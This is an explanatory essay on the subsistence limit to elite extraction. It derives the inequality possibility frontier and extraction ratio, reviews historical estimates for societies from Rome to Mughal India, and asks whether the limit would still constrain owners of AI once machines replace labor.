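# Does the subsistence limit on elite extraction survive when AI replaces labor?

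## The question and the ideas behind it

The subsistence limit is the most a ruling group can take from a society while everyone else survives. In a poor society, people need most of what they produce to stay alive, so little is left to take, and this limits how unequal the society can become. Economic historians compare what landowners, emperors and colonial governments took with this limit.

The limit constrained past rulers because people need a minimum to live, and the rulers needed living people to work for them. Artificial intelligence (AI) might one day do that work. People would still need to eat, but the owners of the machines would no longer depend on other people's labor for their income. It is not obvious what would then stop the owners from taking more than the old limit allowed.

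### One landlord and 99 tenants

A hypothetical valley has one landlord and 99 tenants. Each person needs 10 sacks of grain a year to stay alive and fit for work, and the harvest is 2,000 sacks. If nothing else limits what the landlord can demand, the landlord can take 1,010 sacks and leave the tenants the 990 they need. Demanding more would work for one year at most, because some tenants would starve and nobody would plant their fields. The numbers come from *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011), which uses them for an abstract society of 99 poor people and one rich one.

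Now suppose machines do the planting. The tenants still need their 990 sacks, but next year's harvest no longer depends on whether they get them. The landlord therefore loses that reason to feed them, but might still do so out of kindness, fear or legal duty. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, quote a letter of 30 June 1821 in which the economist David Ricardo concluded that if machinery could do all the work of labor, there "would be no demand for labor".

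Real tenancies were less tidy. *An Estimate of Average Income and Inequality in Byzantium Around Year 1000* (Milanovic 2004) reports figures that the historian Jacques Lefort reconstructed for a tenant household with about ten hectares. The farm produced 20 nomismata (Byzantine gold coins) a year. Production costs took 5.2, rent 5 and tax 1.5, which left 8.3 for a household of 4.3 people, or just under 2 each. Milanovic puts bare subsistence at 3.5. The tenants evidently survived, so he infers that they had other income, from fruit, honey, wine or craft work, and that it was probably just enough to bring them up to the minimum. That last step is partly guesswork, so the figures suggest that the household was under heavy pressure but don't establish how close to subsistence it lived.

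### The terms

The valley example is enough to define the basic terms. In the table, the landlord takes the maximum in both the poor-harvest year and the good-harvest year.

| Term | Meaning | Harvest of 1,050 sacks | Harvest of 2,000 sacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence minimum (s) | The least income on which a person can stay alive and able to work | 10 sacks each | 10 sacks each |
| Surplus | Total income minus what it takes to keep everyone at the subsistence minimum | 50 sacks | 1,000 sacks |
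| Elite | The small group that receives the surplus or most of it; in data, often the top 1% | The landlord | The landlord |
| Extraction | The taking of surplus by an elite, by whatever means (rent, tax, profit, force) | All 50 sacks, as rent | All 1,000 sacks, as rent |
| Gini coefficient | A measure of inequality from 0 (all incomes equal) to 1 (one person has everything) | 0.047 | 0.495 |
| Top income share | The part of total income that goes to the richest group, here the top 1% | 5.7% | 50.5% |

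The landlord's income is 60 sacks in the poor year and 1,010 in the good one, each including the 10 sacks the landlord has to eat. With only two groups, and equal incomes inside each, the Gini is the elite's share of income minus its share of the population. In the good year that is 50.5% minus 1%, or 0.495. The landlord is equally ruthless in both years, but the poor year looks almost equal because there is so little to take.

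Subsistence depends partly on how much work a person does, which matters once machines replace labor. Milanovic's figure of 3.5 nomismata is the cost of a monk's ration in Byzantium, about 2,300 calories a day with almost no meat, which he treats as enough for mere survival. A soldier's ration of about 3,700 calories cost 6 nomismata, and he treats it as enough for a day of hard physical activity. A person whose labor nobody wants therefore costs somewhat less to keep alive than one who has to plow.

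"Elite" is a simplification as well, because an elite usually has several members with claims on the same surplus, and they do not always want the same thing. Lefort's large Byzantine landowner collected 250 nomismata in rent, spent 7 on management and owed 156 in land levies, which left 87. The state got more of the rent than the landowner did.

Top income shares mislead on their own, because the most an elite could take depends on how much income subsistence absorbs. Irarrázaval's *How Much Can Elites Extract?* extends the subsistence limit from the Gini to top income shares. It reports that the top 1% receives 16–17% of income in both low-income and high-income countries. But subsistence absorbs about half of all income in the poor countries and about 4% in the rich ones, so an elite with 16% of income holds roughly a third of the most it could hold in a poor country and roughly a sixth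 in a rich one.

### Where the idea came from

The American economist Simon Kuznets stated the core of the subsistence limit in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality* (1955). He observed that where average income is very low, the poorest cannot fall far below the average, since "otherwise, the groups could not survive". In his purely hypothetical example, the poorest tenth of a poor country could not have much less than 6 or 7% of total income over the long run, while the poorest tenth of a rich country could get by on 2 or 3%.

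This sets a minimum for the poorest, but Kuznets did not derive a limit on the richest from it. His data show why one does not imply the other. The poorest fifth of India's population received 8% of income, against 6% in the United States, as the minimum would suggest. But India's richest fifth also received a larger share, 55% against 44%. The groups in the middle received less in India because it had hardly any middle class. Kuznets also set aside colonies with a small privileged minority, such as Southern Rhodesia, where 5% of the population took 57% of the income. He described the paper as perhaps 5% empirical information and 95% speculation.

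If everyone must keep enough to subsist, the elite can take only what is left, which limits how unequal a society can be. Milanovic drew this conclusion in his work on Byzantium. In a 2004 draft, he had already made the general point that average income sets an upper limit on inequality, and credited Tocqueville and Kuznets with the idea that very poor societies must have had small income differences. In the final version, *An Estimate of Average Income and Inequality in Byzantium Around Year 1000* (Milanovic 2006), he put average income at about 6 nomismata, or 1.7 times the subsistence minimum. Byzantium still turned out to be quite unequal, with a Gini between 0.40 and 0.45.

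Milanovic then applied the idea more widely with Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson. *Measuring Ancient Inequality* (2007) covered 14 societies and named the ceiling the inequality possibility frontier, which is the highest Gini possible at each level of average income if nobody falls below subsistence. It also introduced the extraction ratio, the actual Gini divided by that maximum. By 2011 they had data on 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in the year 14 to British India in 1947.

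The 2011 paper explains why the ordinary maximum of the Gini, with one person holding all the income, is of no use for this purpose. That person "would soon be all alone" because everyone else would die, and the society would cease to exist. This objection is decisive for every society in the paper's sample. It is weaker in the valley with machines, where the landlord would still have 2,000 sacks after everyone else had died.

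### Three questions in one

People who worry about AI and the subsistence limit tend to conflate three questions: whether the maximum an elite could take would rise, whether elites would want to take that much, and whether anything would stop them if they did. Milanovic and colleagues defined the maximum but added that whether an elite fully exploits it is "another matter entirely".

The most the landlord can take is a matter of arithmetic, but two things can change at once. If machines raise the harvest to 10,000 sacks, the landlord can take 9,010 of them, about 90%, with every tenant still fed. This is an effect of ordinary growth, since the maximum share of a very small elite is one minus the ratio of subsistence to average income. The landlord can take the last 10% only by letting the tenants die, and AI might change whether the landlord would lose anything by doing so.

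What elites want is harder to determine, partly because they disagree among themselves. The Byzantine emperor Basil II forced large landowners to return land they had bought cheaply from farmers in distress. Milanovic explains that the state relied on small farmers for taxes and soldiers, and lost both when large landowners took over their farms. So the most powerful man in the empire wanted peasants to keep more than the landowners would have left them. But he wanted this because he needed peasants, and machines could weaken that kind of motive, whereas kindness or pride would not depend on labor in the same way.

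The 2011 paper mentions rebellion and the cost of policing as things that might stop an elite. Either could keep extraction below the maximum, even if the rulers were as greedy as possible. The paper adds that people at subsistence may revolt and overthrow the elite, so the lowest income a ruler can safely impose may not depend only on biological needs.

Keeping the questions apart matters because owners of AI might not take everything they could. In rich countries, the top 1% takes around 16% of income when the arithmetic would permit about 96%. That gap is evidence that a high ceiling does not by itself produce high extraction. But it comes from countries whose elites still needed workers, and in many of them the workers could also vote and strike. It doesn't show how much of the restraint would survive without the need for labor, so it doesn't rule out much higher extraction by owners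 of AI.

### From some work to all work

"AI replaces labor" can mean anything from a machine that takes over one task to machines that take over every task. Partial replacement can have very different results, as the textile industry of Ricardo's time shows. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by around 1795. Spinners lost work, but cheap yarn created a boom in handloom weaving, which absorbed many of them. Then power looms spread in the 1810s. Acemoglu and Johnson report that handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820.

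They think this collapse probably helped change Ricardo's mind. In 1819 he had told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* saying he was convinced that replacing human labor with machinery is "often very injurious" to laborers. He explained that he had wrongly assumed a society's gross income would rise whenever its net income rose. He used "net income" to mean the fund that supported landlords and capitalists, so he was describing a case in which the owners gain while the total that workers live on shrinks.

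Partial automation matters for the subsistence limit because it can divide the population into people the elite needs and people it doesn't. If a machine does half the field work in the valley, the landlord needs about 50 tenants for the same harvest and has no economic use for the other 49. If the landlord puts those 49 to work on new land or in a new trade, the landlord depends on them again. Acemoglu and Johnson treat the creation of new tasks as one of the main conditions for automation to raise wages, and add that workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains.

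Full automation, at the far end of the range, is a state in which machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well as people. It differs from partial automation in that displaced workers have no new trade to move into, because machines can do the new tasks too. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a piece by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, calls such technology "artificial general intelligence" and argues that it could push wages below what a person needs to live.

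People whose wages fall below subsistence can still have incomes above it. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, but still expect most people to end up much better off because they also receive income from sources such as investments. They write for Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, so they have an interest in an optimistic conclusion, but the distinction between wages and income is sound. Whether people without wages could subsist would then depend on what they own or what others give them.

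None of the papers that developed the subsistence limit discusses AI. Milanovic does discuss it in an essay in his online newsletter, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*. He says nobody knows how far AI will reduce the demand for labor, then sketches a society with a "surplus population" at the bottom, living on a minimum benefit for life, and a class of extraordinarily rich people at the top, possibly thousands of them. This pyramid reminds him of pre-industrial societies, but he does not apply the frontier or the extraction ratio to it. Both were designed for societies that would have collapsed without their workers.

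## How the maximum is calculated

Milanovic and colleagues calculate the inequality possibility frontier by assuming that everyone outside the elite receives the subsistence minimum and the elite receives the rest, then working out the Gini at each level of average income. The calculation uses four quantities: the subsistence minimum s, the average income μ, the number of people N, and the elite's share of the population ε.

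### Deriving the formula

Total income is μN. The people outside the elite number (1 − ε)N and receive s each, so together they receive s(1 − ε)N. The elite gets whatever remains. Dividing that by the elite's εN members gives the income of each one:

elite income = [μ − s(1 − ε)] / ε

N cancels out, so the size of the society makes no difference. In the valley's good year, average income was 20 sacks, subsistence was 10 and the elite was 1% of the population. The formula gives (20 − 9.9) / 0.01, which is the landlord's 1,010 sacks.

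The next step is the Gini itself. It equals the average income gap between two people drawn at random (the same person can come up twice), divided by twice the average income. In this society two people have different incomes only if one belongs to the elite and the other does not, and the chance of that is 2ε(1 − ε). The twos cancel, which leaves:

Gini = ε(1 − ε) × (elite income − s) / μ

Milanovic and colleagues start from a longer expression, with additional terms for inequality within each class and overlap between the incomes of different classes. Both terms are zero here because everyone in a class has the same income and every member of the elite is richer than everyone outside it.

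Subtracting s from the elite income in the first formula gives (μ − s) / ε. This makes sense, because the surplus averages μ − s per person and all of it goes to a fraction ε of the people. Putting that into the Gini formula makes ε cancel once:

maximum Gini = (μ − s) / μ × (1 − ε)

It is convenient to write average income as a multiple of subsistence. If μ is α times s, the formula becomes:

maximum Gini = (α − 1) / α × (1 − ε)

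The first factor, (α − 1) / α, is the surplus as a fraction of total income, meaning the share that nobody needs for survival. The second factor is close to 1 when the elite is very small, so the maximum Gini then roughly equals that share.

The valley's numbers come from the 2011 paper's example of 99 poor people and one rich one. If their total income is 1,050 units, α is 1.05 and the maximum Gini is 0.05 / 1.05 × 0.99, or 4.7%. If total income is 2,000 units, α is 2 and the maximum is 0.5 × 0.99, or 49.5%, which is more than ten times as high even though income has not quite doubled.

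These figures are maximums because any transfer from a richer person to a poorer one lowers the Gini. In an example from Milanovic and colleagues, cutting the rich person's income from 1,010 to 1,000 and raising one poor person's from 10 to 20 lowers the Gini from 49.50% to 49.49%. A transfer from poor to rich would raise it, but the poor are already at subsistence.

The maximum Gini also depends on the size of the elite. If ten people share the surplus instead of one, each receives 110 units and the maximum drops from 49.5% to 45%. Yet the ten together hold 55% of all income, more than the 50.5% that the single rich person held, because their total includes the subsistence of ten people. Milanovic and colleagues draw their curve for the extreme case of a one-person elite.

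### Why the curve flattens

For a tiny elite, the formula can also be written as 1 − 1/α, where 1/α is the fraction of income needed for subsistence. Doubling average income halves that fraction, so each doubling moves the maximum half of the remaining distance to 100%.

| Average income as a multiple of subsistence (α) | Part of income that subsistence absorbs | Maximum Gini for a tiny elite |
|---|---|---|
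| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| 78 (United States in 2000) | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The maximum Gini is most sensitive to growth when income is close to subsistence. At 1.05 times subsistence, 1% more income raises the maximum by about 20%. The same increase raises it by about 1% at twice subsistence and by less than 0.1% at 16 times subsistence.

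So AI could make a rich country far richer without raising this maximum much, because it is already close to 100%. If average income in the United States had been ten times as high in 2000, the maximum Gini would have been 99.9% instead of 98.7%. Growth raised the maximum much more in medieval Europe, and it can still do so in the poorest countries today.

### The extraction ratio

Suppose a society has a Gini of 40% and an average income of twice subsistence. Its maximum Gini is 50%, so its extraction ratio, the actual Gini divided by the maximum, is 80%. If average income then grows to five times subsistence and the Gini rises to 48%, the maximum rises to 80% and the extraction ratio falls to 60%, even though incomes have become more unequal. The ratio falls whenever the actual Gini grows by a smaller percentage than the maximum.

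Milanovic and colleagues estimate that the Gini in England and Wales rose from 36.7% in 1290 to 45.0% in 1688, while average income rose from 2.1 to 4.7 times subsistence. The higher income raised the maximum possible Gini from 53.0% to 78.8%, so the extraction ratio, which is the actual Gini as a share of that maximum, fell from 69% to 57%.

An elite can grow richer while the extraction ratio falls. If the elite is tiny and everyone else has the same income, the ratio equals the share of the surplus that the elite takes. In the hypothetical society, the elite first takes 80% of a surplus that averages one subsistence income per person, and later 60% of a surplus four times as large, so its income triples. Everyone else's income more than doubles, from 1.2 to 2.6 times subsistence, but grows by a smaller percentage than the elite's.

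The maximum falls when average income falls. This happened in Russia early in its transition from communism. The extraction ratio would have risen even if the Gini had stayed constant, and Milanovic and colleagues note that the Gini was rising too.

In a rich country, the extraction ratio almost equals the Gini because the maximum is almost 100%. The United States had a Gini of 39.9% in 2000 and an extraction ratio of about 40%. Dividing by the maximum makes a large difference when comparing medieval England with the modern United States, but almost none when comparing two rich countries, or a rich country now with the same country after an AI boom.

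Another difficulty is that the Gini measures inequality among everybody, not only between an elite and the rest. Take the 100 people with a total income of 2,000 again. Suppose 99 of them receive 15 units each and the last person receives 515. Now suppose instead that 50 people receive 10 units each and the other 50 receive 30. The extraction ratio is about 50% in both cases. But in the first society one rich person takes about half of the surplus, while in the second half the people are comfortable, the rest are destitute, and nobody looks much like an elite. Distinguishing between the two cases requires a measure defined for a specific group.

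### The maximum for a single group

Irarrázaval's version does this. It starts from the maximum elite share, the largest share of income that a very small elite can hold:

maximum elite share = 1 − s / average income

Irarrázaval sets s at $600 a year in 2011 international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. That is 85% of the World Bank's extreme poverty line. In a country with an average income of $1,000, people need $600 of every $1,000 to subsist, so an elite can hold at most 40% of income. The maximum is 45% at the world's average income in 1820, about $1,100, and 86% at the 1960 average of about $4,400.

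The formula 1 − s / average income is the same as the frontier formula, (α − 1) / α. The two agree because the Gini of a society with a tiny elite and equal incomes below it is the elite's share of income. For a larger elite, the formula slightly understates the elite's maximum share of total income, because it subtracts the elite's own subsistence along with everyone else's. In the 100-person example, it gives 50% for the one rich person, who actually holds 50.5%. For a richest tenth, it gives 50% when the actual maximum is 55%.

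The second part of Irarrázaval's method measures how much of the surplus a group actually receives. It takes the group's income, subtracts what the group needs for its own subsistence, and divides by the surplus of the whole society. Per head of population, that is:

share of the surplus = (group's income share × average income − group's population share × s) / (average income − s)

Suppose the top 1% receives 16% of income in a country where average income is $1,000. Its income is $160 per head of population. Subsistence takes $6 of that, which leaves $154 of the $400 surplus per head, or 38.5%. In a country where average income is $20,000, a top 1% with the same income share holds 16.5% of the surplus. The two societies that had the same extraction ratio also differ on this measure, since the richest person gets 50.5% of the surplus in the first and 2% in the second.

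Irarrázaval finds that, on average across countries worldwide, the top 1% received around 18% of total income in both 1820 and 2022, while its share of the surplus fell from 40% to 21%.

### How much is subsistence?

All these formulas need a number for s, and economists disagree about it. Milanovic and colleagues use $300 a year in 1990 international dollars. The economic historian Angus Maddison used $400, which he meant to cover somewhat more than physical needs. In the same units, Paul Bairoch's estimate of a purely physical minimum is about $355, and the World Bank's poverty line at the time was about $365. Milanovic and colleagues went lower partly because more than a billion people lived below the World Bank's line, so the physical minimum had to be lower. Another reason was that many societies in their sample were in the tropics, where people need less food, clothing and shelter.

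The choice of subsistence minimum matters most where incomes are low. If average income is $600, a minimum of $300 gives a maximum Gini of 50%, and a minimum of $400 gives 33%. For the United States in 2000, raising the minimum by the same amount lowers the maximum Gini only from 98.7% to 98.3%. An error in the subsistence estimate can therefore make a poor society's elite look much more or less extractive than it was.

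That changes if the minimum is several times higher in a rich country than in a poor one. Irarrázaval's own figures for the United States in 1935 suggest it might be. They rest on an "emergency" budget that Stecker priced in 59 cities for the Works Progress Administration, a federal agency. Irarrázaval chose it over a more generous "maintenance" budget because it was closer to a hard limit, and set the rural cost at three-quarters of the urban one. The resulting minimum ranges from $2,694 a year in largely rural Arkansas to $4,293 in California, in 2011 dollars.

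These amounts are between four and seven times the $600 that Irarrázaval uses for comparisons across countries. At a hypothetical average income of $10,000, the $600 minimum allows an elite to hold 94% of income, and the Californian minimum allows 57%. The difference probably reflects both real costs, such as rent in a city where nobody can build a hut or grow food, and what Americans in 1935 thought nobody should have to go without. Only the real costs have much to do with staying alive, but the data don't separate them from the social expectations.

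### A minimum that rises with income

In *The Inequality Possibility Frontier*, Milanovic (2013) lets the minimum rise with a society's average income and calls it a social minimum. The idea is much older. Adam Smith observed that a laborer in eighteenth-century Europe would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though nobody dies for lack of one. Most of Western Europe applies the same idea by setting the poverty line at a constant proportion of average income, according to a World Bank blog post.

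In the frontier formula, a social minimum m takes the place of s:

maximum Gini = (1 − m / μ) × (1 − ε)

The result depends on how fast the minimum, m, rises. One simple possibility is m = s × α^β, with β between 0 and 1. If β is 0, the minimum never rises and the formula is the one from 2011. If β is 1, the minimum always equals average income and no inequality is possible. If β is one half, the minimum rises by about half a percent for every 1% of growth in average income.

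The table illustrates the calculation for a tiny elite, using the $300 minimum and US income figure from the 2011 paper. It does not reproduce Milanovic's own figures for the social minimum. The last row uses a European-style poverty line, set for simplicity at half of average income.

| How the minimum behaves | Maximum Gini, average income $600 | Maximum Gini, United States in 2000 (average income about $23,300) |
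|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $300 | 50% | 98.7% |
| Rises with income, β = 0.5 | 29% (minimum $424) | 89% (minimum about $2,640) |
| Half of average income, but never below $300 | 50% (minimum $300) | 50% (minimum about $11,650) |

With β at one half, the minimum for the United States is almost nine times as high, but the maximum falls by only about ten points and the extraction ratio rises only from 40% to 45%. The poor society's maximum falls by 21 points, because it has so little surplus that even a small rise in the minimum uses up much of it. This larger effect on the poor society is awkward for a method intended to make the minimum more realistic in rich countries.

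The poverty line has the opposite pattern. It changes nothing in the poor society, where half of average income equals the subsistence minimum, but in the United States in 2000 it halves the maximum and doubles the extraction ratio from 40% to 80%. Once average income passes twice subsistence, the maximum stays at 50% however rich the society becomes. The share of the possible maximum that the American elite was taking in 2000 thus depends almost entirely on what counts as the minimum.

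A social minimum also limits extraction differently from a subsistence minimum. People below subsistence eventually die or become too weak to work, but most people living on less than half the average income in a rich country can still work. An elite that ignores a social minimum therefore doesn't automatically lose its workforce, and the limit holds only if something else enforces it. One candidate is violence, and Milanovic's 2013 paper uses the extraction ratio to study civil conflict.

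### A limit for the long run

The frontier formula takes total income as given and contains no term for work. Nothing in the algebra prevents an elite from taking all of that income in a single year. The rest of the argument comes from how Milanovic and colleagues interpret s. They read the frontier as the highest inequality "sustainable in the long run", meaning that a society could continue at that level across generations.

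On this reading, a society can exceed the limit for a while. Milanovic and colleagues point out that poor people's incomes often fall below the minimum for a month or even a year, and that they survive by borrowing or selling what they own. They cannot do so for long. An extraction ratio above 100% is therefore possible in a single year's data, although it may also reflect an error in the estimate of average income, the Gini or the subsistence minimum.

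Irarrázaval also treats the limit as long-term, meaning that elites cannot keep exceeding it without causing a population collapse or a revolt. The subsistence minimum in that paper covers the calories, clothes and shelter that people need to live and "remain economically active". Irarrázaval compares a society at the maximum to one master with slaves who receive just enough to survive and keep working. More recently, *Long Term Trends in Income and Wealth Inequality in Southern Italy* (2024) places Apulia around 1750 at the frontier, about as unequal as it could be without pushing much of the population below subsistence.

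The formula also covers the case where s is zero, which, taken literally, describes a society whose members need nothing to live. The maximum Gini is then 1 at any level of income, and one person can hold everything. Milanovic and colleagues mention this in a footnote to show that the ordinary Gini, with its maximum of 1, is a special case of their measure.

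## How close past elites came to the limit

Milanovic and colleagues estimated that 28 pre-industrial societies had, on average, about three-quarters of the inequality that the subsistence limit allowed. Nobody surveyed household incomes in the Roman Empire or Mughal India, so economic historians have to reconstruct them. For 18 of the 28 societies, the estimates rely on social tables, which list a society's classes from poorest to richest with each one's estimated size and average income.

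### From a list of classes to a Gini

The social table for Byzantium around the year 1000 has eight rows. Tenants are 37% of the population and have an average income of 3.5 nomismata a year. Farmers are 52% and average 3.8, while the nobility are 0.5% and average 350. Some tables come from people who lived at the time, such as Gregory King, who divided the population of England and Wales in 1688 into 31 classes, from vagrants to lords.

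The other ten societies left different records. A 1427 census of Tuscany covers almost 10,000 households, and the Brazilian census of 1872 distinguishes 813 occupations. For Holland, historians used house rents to estimate people's incomes.

A social table doesn't show how incomes vary within a class, so Milanovic and colleagues calculate two Ginis. The lower one assumes that everybody in a class has the same income. The higher one lets incomes vary within a class but assumes that classes never overlap, so that no tenant in Byzantium is richer than the poorest farmer. The two are usually close, and the extraction ratios use the higher one.

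Calculating the maximum Gini also requires average incomes, which come mostly from Maddison's historical estimates. Average incomes in the 28 societies ranged from 1.5 to 6.8 times the subsistence minimum of $300 in 1990 dollars.

### The results

The mean extraction ratio is 76.8% and the median is 75.5%. The table gives 13 of the 28 cases.

| Society | Average income (multiple of subsistence) | Gini | Maximum Gini | Extraction ratio |
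|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 48.9% | 43.4% | 113% |
| Nueva España, about 1790 | 2.5 | 63.5% | 60.2% | 106% |
| Maghreb, 1880 | 2.3 | 57.1% | 56.7% | 101% |
| Kenya, 1927 | 1.9 | 46.2% | 46.2% | 100% |
| Byzantium, 1000 | 1.8 | 41.1% | 43.7% | 94% |
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 39.4% | 52.6% | 75% |
| Holland, 1732 | 6.8 | 61.1% | 85.2% | 72% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 36.7% | 53.0% | 69% |
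| England and Wales, 1801 | 6.7 | 51.5% | 85.0% | 61% |
| England and Wales, 1688 | 4.7 | 45.0% | 78.8% | 57% |
| England and Wales, 1759 | 5.9 | 45.9% | 82.9% | 55% |
| Kingdom of Naples, 1811 | 2.1 | 28.4% | 52.9% | 54% |
| Java, 1924 | 3.0 | 32.1% | 66.9% | 48% |

Max Roser writes in Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies?* (2013) that inequality in many of these societies was as high as it could have been. That fairly describes the seven societies with extraction ratios above 90%. Ten others had ratios below 70%, so poor agricultural societies did not always end up near the limit.

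England's extraction ratio kept falling until 1759, then rose from 55% to 61% by 1801. Over those years the maximum possible Gini rose by only two points, while the actual Gini rose by almost six. England was by then on the flat part of the curve, where almost any increase in inequality raises the extraction ratio.

Foreign rule seems to have raised extraction considerably. *Ancient Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson 2008), an earlier version of the study with 27 societies, estimated that a colony's extraction ratio was about 14 points higher than that of an independent society with the same average income and level of urbanization. The estimate rises to 27 points after also accounting for population density, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Colonies also varied. Java, under Dutch rule in 1924, had the lowest ratio in the sample, but it was also the most densely populated,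 and denser societies tended to have lower ratios.

### Ratios above 100%

Four societies were at or above the maximum, which should be impossible for long. Only Mughal India and Nueva España, the Spanish colony centered on Mexico, need a special explanation, because Kenya and the Maghreb were so close to 100%.

Some people may really have been living below subsistence. Milanovic and colleagues preferred this explanation in 2008. They argued that a table with few classes misses some inequality, so the true Gini was probably higher than their estimate, and that $300 was already a low minimum. They inferred that part of the population could not afford to survive, and that such societies were not viable as they stood. In 2011 they still thought that the harsh reputation of both societies fitted this explanation, but they gave equal weight to measurement error.

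Errors of about a tenth could explain the ratios above 100%. Mughal India's ratio drops to 100% if average income was $587 instead of $530, or if people could survive on $271 instead of $300. An error of similar size would be enough for Nueva España. Few historians would claim to know the average income of an eighteenth-century empire to within a tenth.

Mughal India's result also depends on how the Gini accounts for differences within classes. Its table has only four classes, and its two Gini estimates are ten points apart. The lower one, 38.5%, gives an extraction ratio of 89%. Nueva España's table has three classes, but its extraction ratio is above 100% with either Gini.

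Measurement error therefore looks like the better explanation for Mughal India, while either explanation could fit Nueva España. Milanovic and colleagues also favor measurement error in a modern case, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had a ratio of 123% in 2004. They think it very likely that the official figures understated the country's income.

None of this means that people in Mughal India or Nueva España had enough to eat. The ratio doesn't measure hunger directly, and it can be under 100% even when many people live below subsistence, if the elite leaves part of the surplus to a middle class.

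### How much inequality do the tables miss?

The economist Jørgen Modalsli thinks the published Ginis are too low because the incomes of real classes overlap. Some Byzantine tenants, for example, must have been richer than some farmers, especially as the two classes had almost the same average income. In *Inequality and growth in the very long run* (2011), he recalculated the Ginis for 25 of the societies, allowing for this overlap.

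The recalculation requires a guess about how much incomes varied within each class. Modalsli found that, in nine countries between 1970 and 2007, the standard deviation of income within a typical occupation was at least as large as the average income. If the standard deviation within each historical class equaled the class's average income, Byzantium's Gini would rise from 41% to 64%, Naples's from 28% to 55%, and Java's in 1924 from 32% to 55%. The two lowest extraction ratios in the sample may therefore be low in large part because of how the records grouped people.

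But dividing these higher Ginis by the maximums from 2011 gives extraction ratios of 104% for Naples, 118% for Rome and 146% for Byzantium, all above the 100% that a subsistence limit allows. If the subsistence minimum is a real limit, incomes within the poorest classes cannot have varied as much as incomes within a modern occupation do. French farm laborers and servants in 1788, for example, were 36% of the population and averaged $312 a year. If the minimum was $300, nearly all of them must have had incomes close to that.

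Modalsli tried versions in which nobody's income falls below subsistence. This restriction lowers the estimates a lot for Byzantium and Kenya, where average incomes were close to subsistence, and hardly changes some of the others. The corrected Ginis are still higher than those that ignore differences within classes, so the published ratios are probably too low, though by less than the simplest correction implies.

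Modalsli also doubts that the minimum was so strict. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that poor families in pre-industrial England had too few surviving children to replace themselves, while rich families had more than enough, so descendants of the rich kept moving down into poorer classes. A poor class could therefore live for generations on less than it needed to replace itself, as long as people from richer classes kept falling into it. This makes a ratio above 100% weaker evidence that a society was about to collapse.

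Milanovic and colleagues defend the tables by arguing that their compilers recorded the divisions they saw around them, listing few classes where divisions were sharp and more where society was more finely graded. They also found in 2008 that the number of classes had no clear effect on the Gini. In a larger study, *Estimating Historical Inequality from Social Tables* (2023), von Fintel, Links and Green collected 108 tables covering more than a thousand years and also found no systematic relationship between the number of classes and measured inequality.

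The same study found that grouping the poor together can bias the result downward, even when their incomes differ only a little. China in 1880 looks especially vulnerable to this bias, because nearly everyone is in the poorest of its table's three classes. Its extraction ratio of 55% is among the lowest in the sample.

Some outside evidence suggests that China and Naples really were fairly equal. For 12 societies, Milanovic and colleagues compared average income with the wage of an unskilled rural worker. Average income was only 1.3 times the wage in China and 1.5 times in Naples, against 2.9 times in England in 1801 and 4.2 times in Nueva España. The wage is a poor guide to landlords' incomes, but a gap this small is hard to reconcile with most people being far poorer than average.

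The errors mostly don't change how societies compare with one another, which matters more for the history of extraction. Modalsli found that only around a tenth of pairwise rankings changed. With the corrected Ginis and the 2011 maximums, England's extraction ratio is 108% in 1290, 77% in 1688 and 75% in both 1759 and 1801. The long fall remains, but the rise between 1759 and 1801 disappears.

*Historical social tables* (Erfurth, Gómez León and colleagues, 2026), which Milanovic co-wrote, shows that different methods can produce substantially different estimates of inequality, and proposes standard templates to make the tables more comparable.

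### How much depends on the subsistence line?

The table recalculates four extraction ratios with lines below and above $300, leaving the Ginis and average incomes unchanged.

| Society | $200 line | $300 line | $400 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mughal India, 1750 | 79% | 113% | 199% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 53% | 69% | 98% |
| England and Wales, 1801 | 57% | 61% | 64% |
| United States, 2000 | 40% | 40% | 41% |

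With a subsistence line of $400, Mughal India's ratio is absurd, which suggests that the line is too high for these income estimates. With a line of $200, England's ratio no longer falls between 1290 and 1801. Economists usually put bare subsistence well above $200, so the fall in England's ratio is probably real, but it is less certain than it looks from the single published series. The contrast between the past and the modern United States holds with all three subsistence lines.

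Newer work on ancient empires has the same problem. *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires* (Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel, 2025) uses separate social tables for the regions of each empire instead of one table for the whole. It estimates extraction ratios of 69% for Rome around the year 165, 80% for Han China around the year 2 and 89% for the Aztec Empire around 1492. The 2011 figure for Rome was 75%, but it described the empire 150 years earlier and assumed a much lower average income.

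These ratios are based on a physical minimum of about $300. Alfani and colleagues also use a social minimum of $400. If the maximum were based on that line, their Ginis and incomes would give ratios of about 83% for Rome, 103% for Han China and 119% for the Aztecs. The three empires would stay in the same order, and all of them would still have extracted far more than rich countries do today.

Their tables also show that heavy extraction did not require everyone to live at the edge of survival. The largest class in the Roman Empire, 57% of the population, averaged about $536 a year, and the largest in Han China, 61% of the population, averaged about $412. Only about 15% of people in each empire were at the physical minimum.

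### Slave societies and settler colonies

Slavery is a good test of the subsistence limit because slaves had little power to keep anything for themselves. The 28 societies did not include the Caribbean slave colonies. Irarrázaval added Jamaica around 1774, Haiti in 1780, the Cape Colony in 1700 and Brazil in 1872, and compared the income share of the top 1% with the maximum elite share.

In Jamaica and Haiti, where slaves were more than 90% of the population, the elite held practically all income above subsistence but did not exceed that maximum. Irarrázaval takes this as evidence that slaveholders deliberately left slaves enough to survive and keep working. Two settler colonies, the United States in 1774 and Australia in 1870, were the farthest below their maximums, and workers there could leave and claim land of their own. Russia in 1811, which had serfs, was closer to its maximum than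 France in 1788 or England in 1758.

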